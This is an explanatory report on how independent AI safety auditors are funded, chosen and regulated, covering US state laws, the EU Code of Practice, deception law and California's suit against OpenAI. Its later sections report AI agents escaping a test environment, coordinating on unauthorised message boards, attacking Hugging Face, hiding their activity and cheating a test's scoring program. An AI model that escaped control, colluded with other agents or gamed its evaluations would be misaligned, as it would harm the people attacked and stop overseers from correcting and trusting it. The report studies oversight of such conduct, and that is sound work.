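| Government assignment | An agency or a lottery | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The government |
| Licensed IVOs | The developer, from a list of licensed bodies | The developer | The developer can switch, and the government can revoke the licence |
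| Liability insurance | The insurer, but the developer selects the insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because they argue that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support enough assessors. An assessor's income would no longer depend on the particular company it was assessing.

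One proposal is for the developers' Frontier Model Forum to start a fund for assessors by convening its founding members and providing the first money. This is practical because the forum already exists and its members can afford it, but assessors would still depend on the industry as a whole. Suppose five developers each pay $10 million a year, and the fund gives one assessor $5 million. A developer unhappy with that assessor couldn't cancel the grant alone. But if contributions are voluntary, it could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the fund's money, which gives the fund's managers a reason to avoid assessors who upset developers. Making the contributions compulsory would remove that threat.

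All five developers might also share an interest in mild assessments, in which case pooling their money would change little. Who distributes the money therefore matters at least as much as who provides it. Kalkar and colleagues treat collecting funds and distributing them as separate problems. Developers could supply all the money without having any say in who received it.

Under government assignment, an agency chooses the auditor or does the audit itself. Stein and colleagues recommend a mixture of public and private auditing. Public bodies would be directly involved in safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model, partly because those tests involve very sensitive information. Private auditors, under public oversight, could more efficiently check a company's management and security and run tests that need only ordinary access. This division makes sense because a government can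 protect secrets and compel cooperation better than a small nonprofit, while private firms already have a lot of experience with security audits. But it would be expensive, and Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public staff.

Using public auditors also introduces the government's own interests into the audits. A lottery among qualified private auditors would give ministers less influence over individual audits, although someone would still have to decide who is qualified.

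### Would competing verifiers repeat the failure of credit ratings?

Independent verification organisations, or IVOs, are meant to combine public goals with private expertise. The government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses these private bodies to certify developers against them. Certified developers get some protection from lawsuits, and an IVO that fails to secure the outcomes can lose its licence. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a version of the idea called regulatory markets. Fathom, a nonprofit, has since turned a related proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation, and Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme.

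AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains the reasoning behind the design, although it goes on to criticise it. Legislators understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and any rules they set in advance will soon be out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology than an agency would be, and competition should push them to improve their tests. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, thinks IVOs could also "insulate the facts" about a model from political decisions about what to do with it.

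The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, rejects both arguments. On the political argument, he points out that facts about the safety of vaccines haven't protected vaccines from politics. His main objection is that competition would favor lenient auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-certified rating agencies to rate packages of loans, and took a package to a more compliant agency if the first one wouldn't give it the top rating. The penalties for a careless rating were years away and never threatened to put an agency out of business, but a strict agency lost customers at once. Scholl expects IVOs to apply the minimum standard the government will accept, and to compete on speed and cost.

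A developer choosing an IVO would probably care much more about speed than fees. Suppose a strict IVO takes eight weeks and charges $3 million, while a lenient one takes two weeks and charges $1 million. If the new model would earn the developer $10 million a week, choosing the strict IVO costs it $2 million more in fees and $60 million in delayed revenue. Even if a public fund paid the fees, the developer would still want the lenient IVO. A minimum testing period for every IVO would do more to remove that incentive. AEF-1's figure of 20 days could be a starting point, though a minimum period wouldn't ensure that an IVO tests thoroughly.

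The legal protection increases the pressure by making a certificate more valuable. If a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $50 million a year and a certificate would prevent 80% of that, the certificate is worth $40 million a year, which gives the developer good reason to shop around for one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

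Defenders of licensing can reply that governments would hold IVOs to account for outcomes, whereas rating agencies mostly answered to their customers. This is reasonable for frequent harms. If users of certified models kept losing money to the same kind of fraud, a regulator would notice within months and could act. The reply is much weaker for rare disasters, because a lenient IVO might certify dangerous models for ten years before a catastrophe occurred. Corporate bond ratings also show a milder bias than the 2008 crisis suggests. They rose only modestly after S&P began charging issuers, and the rise may partly reflect better information. Scholl is probably right about the direction of the bias, but the comparison with rating agencies doesn't establish that AI verification would fail as badly.

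Customers may not want strict verification. Scholl observes that people who buy a building usually want it to meet a demanding fire code, because their own property would burn. Companies that buy access to an AI model may care less about its worst risks, since much of the harm would fall on other people. Some might prefer a model with a lenient certificate if it refused fewer requests.

The two main versions of the proposal also differ in the penalties they allow. Under Hadfield and Clark's, a private regulator could impose meaningful penalties on a developer. According to Scholl, Fathom's version has no such penalties, so an IVO that wanted to punish a developer would have to give up the client, and it would probably overlook a lot before doing that. An IVO that could impose a fine, or forbid one use of a model, could respond to a moderate fault without losing its income. Clark's involvement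 is a reason to look closely at the proposal, because Anthropic would be one of the developers that chose and paid the verifiers. But the case for the proposal depends on how the incentives would work, which outsiders can judge for themselves.

Random assignment would stop developers from choosing the most compliant verifier. Scholl objects that it would also end the competition that defenders of IVOs expect to produce better tests. A weighted lottery might avoid this tradeoff. If re-checks showed that one verifier's work was twice as accurate as another's, the regulator could give the more accurate verifier twice the chance of being chosen. Verifiers would still compete, but to impress the regulator rather than developers, as the auditors in Gujarat did once their fee depended on accuracy. Accuracy about AI risk is so hard to measure that the weights would have to depend on simpler measures,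 such as whether another team could reproduce a verifier's scores.

### Would insurers be better judges?

One alternative, proposed in AI Frontiers, is mandatory liability insurance. Every developer would have to insure itself against the harm it might cause. The developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the risk to please a client would eventually have to pay the claims from its own capital.

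Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and poor safeguards raise the annual chance of a full claim from 0.1% to 1%. The expected cost of claims rises from $1 million to $10 million a year. An insurer that misses the added risk and charges only $1 million would lose $9 million a year on average, so it has a reason to send competent evaluators and to want the truth from them. For anyone worried about conflicts of interest, the scheme's main attraction is that the evaluator's client would lose money when the evaluation is wrong.

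Premiums could also inform the public. If an insurer charged $10 million a year for $1 billion of cover, readers could infer that it put the annual chance of a full claim at no more than about 1%, since the premium also has to pay for smaller claims, expenses and profit. Few statements about AI risk are backed by that much money. Developers would probably resist publishing their premiums, but a law requiring insurance could also require them to.

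The incentive stops at the policy limit. If a disaster caused $100 billion of damage, the insurer in this example would still pay only $1 billion. It would have no financial reason to distinguish a developer that might cause $100 billion of damage from one equally likely to cause $1 billion. A higher compulsory limit would help, but an insurer can cover only as much as its own and its reinsurers' capital allows. An insurer that expected a catastrophe to bankrupt it might accept the premiums and hope for the best, much as the rating agencies did.

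Insurers also care only about harm that somebody can successfully sue for. If a model slightly weakened thousands of people's judgment, or helped a criminal whom nobody caught, the insurer might never receive a claim. For rare disasters, it would have no past claims to base prices on, so it would have to rely on the same uncertain evaluations as everyone else. Insurance is therefore a good way to get honest assessments of moderate, fairly common harms such as data breaches, but for the worst risks it would at best supplement tests by someone else.

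### Who would check the auditors?

Licensing an IVO and setting an insurance premium both depend on somebody being able to recognise poor evaluation. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes that the European Union set up an expert body to do this for general-purpose AI (GPAI). The taskforce would vet and approve outside evaluators, review their fitness periodically and set standards for their conduct. The paper's model for the standards is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

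The taskforce would also examine the methods and results of individual evaluations, before and after a model's release. These would include evaluations by developers and by the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models, as well as by outside groups. Including the AI Office is valuable because government evaluators can also make mistakes or come under political pressure, and inspecting only private auditors would not reveal these problems.

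The taskforce could do useful work without being wiser than the people it oversees. It could repeat a random sample of tests on a stored copy of the model, compare the scores and publish the differences. Journalists and rival researchers could read those comparisons, so the public could check the taskforce without an endless chain of overseers. Repeating tests can't settle a judgment about risk, but the taskforce could still ask whether an evaluator wrote down its threshold before seeing the score.

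Punishing bad auditors may be harder than detecting them. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left, and that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of just $745,000. AI auditing could have the same problem. If five licensed verifiers each did a fifth of the work and the government struck one off, the other four would each have to take on 25% more work, possibly during a busy year of releases. A verifier that knew this would not fear for its licence. Smaller penalties are more believable, such as suspending the individuals responsible, making the verifier repay its fee, or barring it from one type of test for a year.

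### Would strict rules leave too few competent people?

Strict rules could exclude many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models, because most of them learned to do so at a developer. Suppose 200 people could lead a test of whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and 60% of them have worked or consulted for a leading developer in the past four years. A four-year cooling-off period, which would bar that group from evaluating the industry, would leave 80. If the rules also excluded people who own shares in a developer or live with someone who works for one, and a quarter of the 80 did, 60 would remain. Those 60 would have to evaluate every developer and also staff the government institutes and the oversight body.

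These figures are invented, but the shortage is real. METR struggles to hire enough researchers even with plenty of money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys which found that auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections and are concentrated in well-resourced places. Researchers from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's social impact. Some of the shortage therefore depends on who gets money and access. Training more people would ease the shortage, but it would take years, and developers are releasing models now.

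Limits on income from a single client have a similar problem. The international ethics code for accountants considers a firm's independence threatened if one listed client supplies more than 15% of its fees two years in a row. An AI evaluator paid only by developers would need at least seven equal-sized clients to stay under that limit, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. With five such clients at 15% each, the evaluator would still need to earn 25% of its income elsewhere. It could test models for banks or governments, but those customers may not need the same skills.

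Disclosure preserves much more expertise than exclusion because people with conflicts can keep working. But the experiments on disclosure showed that readers don't always correct enough for a conflict they have been told about. The heart associations compromise by letting a guideline panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer on an evaluation team could help build the test software and explain how the company's systems work, while colleagues without such ties set the threshold and write the conclusion. This would protect the decisions that depend most on judgment, but the engineer could still steer the team away from an awkward test, so those colleagues should choose the tests too.

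Evaluators could also apply stricter rules to some tasks than others. A wrong decision to release a model with Critical abilities could be disastrous, so the people who advise on it should have no financial interest in the answer, even if such people are hard to find. More financial ties are acceptable in a routine comparison of two chatbots, especially if anyone can rerun it.

### Which ties would the rules remove?

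No single proposal removes all of an auditor's ties to developers, and some replace one tie with another.

| Rule | Ties it removes or weakens | Ties that survive |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Control by the developer under evaluation; undisclosed stakes held by its competitors | Hope of future access; past jobs and job offers that the evaluator doesn't volunteer |
| The forum's terms for embedded evaluators | Ownership by developers, large side contracts, pay that depends on findings | Flat fees from a client that may not renew; shared donors |
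| Rotation | Friendship and familiarity | Hope of a job with the developer or a later contract |
| Cooling-off periods | Recent employment | Shares the person has kept; old friendships |
| Pooled fund | Dependence on one developer's fees | Dependence on the industry; need for access |
| Government assignment | Auditor shopping; pressure to win the next contract | The government's own interest in its AI industry |
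| Licensed IVOs | Ties that the licence forbids | The developer's power to choose, pay and replace the verifier |
| Mandatory insurance | The evaluator's reason to please the developer | The developer's choice of insurer; indifference to harm above the policy limit |

Almost all of the proposed rules would still allow evaluators to share donors. Bak-Coleman describes many of the forum's twelve members as part of a network that grew on money from effective altruism. Rules about developers' money don't prevent evaluators from sharing donors and may even make it more common, since an evaluator that gives up fees needs donations. A regulator that wants a second opinion should therefore check whether the two evaluators share donors.

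Most of these rules also leave evaluators dependent on developers for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that ordinary outside access isn't enough for many rigorous audits, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Even if a pooled fund paid an evaluator generously for ten years, a developer could still refuse it access. Some researchers have called for a safe harbour, a promise by developers not to cut off or sue good-faith testers. That would protect people who test public models, but it wouldn't give anyone access to unreleased ones. For that, a developer would have to give up its right to refuse, either in a contract it can't end early or because a law requires it.

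## What does the law require of auditors and of safety claims?

As NPR reported shortly after President Trump met the heads of the big AI companies on 29 September 2026, no law then in force required developers to have outsiders evaluate their models. But Illinois had already passed a law requiring a yearly audit starting in 2028. The table compares the Illinois law with three other state laws, the European Union's voluntary code and the accord from the White House meeting. A dash marks a point that is unclear from the text or from press accounts of it.

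| Instrument | Is an outside check compulsory? | Who qualifies | Who selects and pays | Ties it bars | What becomes public | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | For companies that sign, with two exceptions | Experts in the risk who can test models | The developer | Financial, operational or management dependence; control over conclusions | A summary of the developer's report, where needed to reduce risk | Since August 2025 |
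| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, a yearly compliance audit | A competent third party with experience of using frontier-safety experts | The developer | A financial interest in each other; pay that depends on the result | A summary and a redacted report | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | Auditors that the state designates as IVOs | The developer, if it wants an IVO | Operational or management dependence; pay that depends on the result | The state's criteria, but no individual audits | Criteria due by 2028 |
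| California AB 1405 | No | Registered auditors | Normally the developer | Interests likely to impair independence; checking one's own work; some past and future jobs | The auditor's registration details | From 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | — | The developer | None | How far outside evaluators took part | From 2027 |
| White House Accord | No, the companies only pledged one | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | — | — | — | Signed 29 September 2026 |

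None of these copies the arrangement in the Gujarat trial, where somebody other than the client picked and paid the auditor.

### A compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as the first American state AI law to require independent auditors. The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must hire a third party every year to check that it complies with section 10 of the Act.

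Under section 10, a developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new model. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The auditor therefore has to consider whether the developer's public assurances are true. A thorough auditor would compare system cards and press statements with the company's internal records.

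The auditor doesn't have to test a model, though, and as in other compliance reviews, the developer writes the framework.

The developer can't hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, but the Act doesn't define that term. If Anthropic still owns its stake in Goodfire, for instance, it couldn't hire Goodfire as its auditor, but OpenAI could. Accenture is a harder case because it promotes Anthropic's tools, which might count as a financial interest in Anthropic or merely as a contract. The ban doesn't stop a developer from hiring an auditor who used to work there or who hopes to be hired again next year.

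However, the audit report must name everyone who worked on it and disclose any conflicts of interest they have. With the names, outsiders could look up the auditors' careers, as Bak-Coleman did with METR and Transluce. The developer may redact the public copy to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but would struggle to justify removing a name on those grounds.

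The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to work on company premises and forbid it to take notes or copies. If the two later disagreed about what the auditor had seen, the auditor might have no record to support its account.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. The Attorney General is also entitled only to a redacted copy, although an investigation could presumably obtain the rest. The 30 days start when the report arrives, and the Act doesn't forbid replacing the auditor before then, so a developer that learned early of bad findings could try to switch auditors.

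### California regulates auditors but requires no audit

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 became law without an earlier provision that would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. AI Frontiers, which describes that provision, reported that the bill had failed. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system but doesn't decide the case.

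SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs, the private verifiers whose merits are disputed. No developer has to use one. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence. Nobody has to publish the individual assessments, so a developer could keep an unfavorable one private.

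The other law, AB 1405, applies to auditors whether or not they become IVOs. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit, meaning a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon probably isn't covered, so much of what METR and Apollo do could fall outside the law. The law might cover a check on whether a developer follows the safety framework that California already requires.

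CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes the enacted text and summaries of earlier versions, which show how the rules on auditors taking jobs with clients changed. One earlier version barred an auditor from taking such a job for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars people from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, but lets them start one the day after it ends. It also requires anyone who had significant responsibility for the matter under audit to wait 12 months after leaving the company before auditing it.

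If this rule had applied to METR's assessment of Anthropic, the evaluator in job talks would have had to end the talks or leave the team. The law's general ban is broader than Illinois's because it covers any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. Accenture's promotion of Anthropic's tools could well be such a relationship.

Registration is weak evidence of an auditor's quality, because applicants don't have to pass a test of competence. They supply their contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and an account of their procedures, including the basis for any claims about the procedures' accuracy. Registered auditors must display their registration number in advertisements, which could give customers too much confidence in them, but the state must also publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement.

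An auditor must describe in its report any important gaps in the evidence or access it had. Outside readers need this information, but the report goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require the client to publish it.

Other legislatures have gone further with IVOs. According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs under the state's pilot, and a certificate from one would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs.

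### Disclosure in New York and promises elsewhere

As introduced, New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to retain third-party auditors, but legislators removed this requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley.

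The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also summarise to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. The disclosure is still useful, because a developer that exaggerated their role would risk a penalty.

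The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but NPR notes that it only recommends using outside evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign to show that they comply with the Act, is stricter. Signatories commit to having independent external evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, such as helping people make weapons or escaping human control. Under the Code, evaluators are independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reach their conclusions free from its control. The Code doesn't specify what percentage of an evaluator's income can come from the developer before the evaluator counts as dependent.

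A signatory can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process. The developer then relies on the kind of comparison Anthropic made between Opus 5 and Fable 5, with the same danger that small increases in risk go unnoticed. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators but couldn't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few qualified evaluators are available, developers might need this exception fairly often.

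The White House Accord is weaker than the Code because no law backs it. The executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to have an outsider assess their safety practices. ITPro reports that OpenAI cites its November agreements with four evaluators as support for this pledge. No court could order a company to hire an auditor under the Accord, but a company that falsely claimed to have kept its promise could be liable under the ordinary law on deceptive statements.

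### When is a safety claim unlawful?

In the United States, the main national law against misleading business statements is the Federal Trade Commission Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something that would affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes the claim.

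These rules usually don't apply to vague praise, which lawyers call puffery if no reasonable customer would take it as a statement of fact. In 2000 an American appeals court held that the pizza chain Papa John's couldn't be sued over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." on its own, since nobody can measure "better". The court thought the slogan became misleading when it ran alongside specific comparisons of sauce and dough, but Papa John's still won because its rival hadn't shown that the slogan affected what customers bought. By the same reasoning, a court might treat "better aligned" as puffery on a billboard but as a factual claim in a system card full of test results.

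Regulators can more easily punish a company for a false claim when the claim can be checked. The FTC alleged in 2020 that the video-call company Zoom had promised end-to-end encryption, which means that only the people on a call can unscramble it, while keeping keys that could unlock meetings. Engineers could establish whether Zoom had such keys, and Zoom settled. If Zoom had promised only to "take privacy seriously", the FTC would have had to argue about how much protection that promise required.

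The same applies to safety. If a developer promises that a person watches every test in which a model can reach the internet, the logs of a single unwatched test would prove the promise false. If it promises "robust oversight" instead, it could call almost any amount of monitoring robust, and the state would need experts to argue otherwise. The law therefore gives developers a reason to be vague, but readers have more reason to trust a precise claim because the company making it takes a greater legal risk.

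Calling a claim an opinion doesn't always protect the speaker from liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about documents for selling shares, the US Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The belief may be sincere, but investors would assume that the company had a proper basis for it. A developer selling shares to the public might mislead investors in a similar way if it wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" without ever having tested them.

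Illinois and New York have added laws that specifically ban AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not misstate whether they follow their own frameworks. Both states exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer whose own researchers had warned that a claim was wrong would find it hard to use this defence. A developer that could point to a favourable outside evaluation might succeed, even if the evaluation turned out to be mistaken.

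The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. $1 million is less than a day's revenue even for a company that just reaches the $500 million revenue threshold. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, so a researcher who spotted a false claim couldn't sue over it under these laws.

Neither ban applies to evaluators, but an evaluator that lied about its independence could face action under general laws against fraud and deception. The FTC Act covers companies that operate for profit, so the FTC has authority over Irregular but little authority over genuine nonprofits such as METR. State attorneys general can act against charities that mislead donors.

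On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The investigation does not mean that any of them broke the law.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The summary of Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) mentions deceptive safety claims first, while the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) focuses on the allegation that OpenAI developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

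The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes both accusations. It alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured its users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to prevent a breakout. It calls these statements misleading and alleges that the facts were different:

- OpenAI left out or removed safeguards from experimental models, although it knew that such models could behave destructively.
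- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment.
- It claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.
- It failed to follow its own internal policies.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

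The suit therefore rests only partly on misleading safety statements. The title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community, and a business can create one without making a false statement. The Unfair Competition Law covers unfair and unlawful practices as well as deceptive ones. California could therefore win without the court finding OpenAI's safety claims misleading, so readers will need to check the grounds of the judgment.

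The exact wording of the assurances could decide that part of the case. The complaint's opening paragraphs paraphrase them without quotations or dates, alleging, for example, that OpenAI described its experimental testing as under "constant oversight". If OpenAI used those or similar words, the state could compare them with monitoring records from the weeks before the attack. If OpenAI said only that its monitoring was "robust", it could argue that this was true even though the monitoring missed something. Similarly, one breakout would disprove a promise that models couldn't break out, but not necessarily a statement that OpenAI had designed its environments to prevent breakouts.

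The possible penalty is also uncertain, because the Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each violation and the total depends mainly on how a court counts violations. The maximum would be $200,000 for eighty violations, or $2.5 billion if the court counted a million misled users separately. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to the company than a penalty at the lower end of that range.

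The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), published before any court had tested these allegations, quotes a response from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri that NBC Los Angeles had obtained. Pusateri said that since the attack OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem, and that it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. He also objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

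If the court accepts his account, it might be lenient because OpenAI was open after the attack. But that openness doesn't show that what the company said before the attack was true. Nor does the objection that OpenAI is being singled out, because other labs' failures wouldn't make OpenAI's assurances accurate. That objection is a stronger argument against the claim that OpenAI's internal culture was to blame, since labs with different cultures had similar incidents.

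The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri said that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. If the allegation is true, even a state with the power to subpoena documents had trouble checking a developer's account of its own safety.

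### What does an auditor risk by being wrong?

The new laws pose little risk to an AI auditor who wrongly certifies a developer. Under the Act that the Illinois General Assembly passed, every penalty connected with the audit falls on the developer. The lead auditor must sign a statement certifying the results, but the Act sets no fine for doing so carelessly. The developer could sue the auditor under ordinary contract or negligence law, but it would rarely want to do so over a report that was too favorable.

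California can suspend or terminate an IVO's designation for material misrepresentations in its audit reports, or for conduct that casts doubt on its competence. It can also remove a registered auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, it must give the auditor notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. These penalties are for breaking the rules, and an auditor that followed accepted standards but reached the wrong answer wouldn't necessarily have done so.

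Someone harmed by a wrongly certified model could try to sue the auditor under older law, but cases about accountants suggest that would be hard. In *Ultramares* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for negligence over a balance sheet the lender had relied on, though it still allowed claims of fraud. The judges feared that one careless mistake could otherwise make accountants liable to any number of strangers for any amount. In *Bily* (1992), California's Supreme Court also largely limited negligence claims to the auditor's client, but allowed some claims by people the auditor had intended to influence. Most victims of an AI-driven cyberattack would not have relied on the auditor's report or even heard of the auditor.

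Those cases were about lost money, and courts are often more willing to help people who suffer physical injury. In 1969 a California appeals court allowed a woman to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. The publisher had encouraged shoppers to trust its seal, though it hadn't made or sold the shoes. An AI auditor that advertised its certificate to the public could face a similar claim from a user who chose a product because of the certificate. A bystander who hadn't seen the certificate would have a weaker case.

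Financial auditors face a much more direct risk when a company sells shares to the public. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue an auditor that agreed to have its report included in the offering documents if the audited accounts contained an important error. Investors don't have to prove that the auditor meant to deceive them, and to avoid liability the auditor must prove that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds for believing the accounts. If investors lost $400 million because of such an error, an auditor that had skipped basic checks could be liable for much of that, which is a strong reason to do them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can also fine the firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

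Legislators couldn't simply copy this system for AI. A share's price gives courts a rough measure of what investors lost, and the buyers are a known group, whereas an AI model could harm anyone. It would be more practical to fine an auditor for certifying work it hadn't done, such as a review of logs it had never opened. A court could establish whether the auditor did the work without deciding how dangerous the model was.

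In Illinois, a false assurance could currently go unpunished under the Act. If a lenient auditor wrongly certified a developer and the developer repeated the finding in good faith, the good-faith exception might protect the developer, and the Act sets no penalty for the auditor. New York's law does not provide for audits, but it leaves a developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for a disaster, such as an evaluator that had cleared the model. The law sets no penalty for the evaluator.

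Licensed accountants who audit AI in California have more to lose than other registered auditors. They can meet AB 1405's independence rules by following those of their own profession, and the state's Board of Accountancy investigates them if they break the law. The board can revoke their licence to practise public accountancy, so an accounting firm could lose its other business over a bad AI audit. A specialist AI evaluator without such a licence risks only removal from the registry and action by the Attorney General.

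## How independent were the evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026?

The outside evaluators who worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were mostly free to reach their own conclusions, but the companies decided what they could examine and limited what they could publish. Each evaluator's freedom depended on a private agreement, and these agreements differed a lot. METR got the widest access at Anthropic in October. Its work at OpenAI had started a few months earlier with a two-day visit.

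### Six days at OpenAI

In late July, OpenAI let outsiders investigate how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them under a contract with METR. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

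METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. The credits are a weaker tie than a $400,000 payment because they went into the investigation. OpenAI also limited how fast the team could use the models, and therefore how much material it could process. At METR's request, OpenAI raised the limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

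OpenAI had more influence over the questions. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. Six resemble questions that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. METR essentially answered yes, because perhaps 30–40% of the targets were impossible to break in the required way, and agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. That is probably right, but it also suits OpenAI because it puts part of the blame on a faulty test.

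The agreement left out three other topics that METR had proposed: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, and events before 26 June or after 13 July. OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise the company's systems after 13 July. METR's report mentions both but relies on OpenAI's account of them. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but weak evidence of how well OpenAI supervised them.

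The team depended on OpenAI for its records too. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion, so the set could miss agents that used the message board without joining the break-in. After METR noted gaps in its drafts, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. The extra time let the team correct at least one mistake. Until its third visit, the team thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was usually the name of an agent that organised many of the others.

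METR then checked whether its transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. It estimated that the agents whose transcripts it had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check could miss a small gap, because if 1% of the messages came from agents whose transcripts were missing, a random sample of 100 would contain none of those messages about 37% of the time. The check is still better evidence than an assurance from OpenAI would have been, although OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board.

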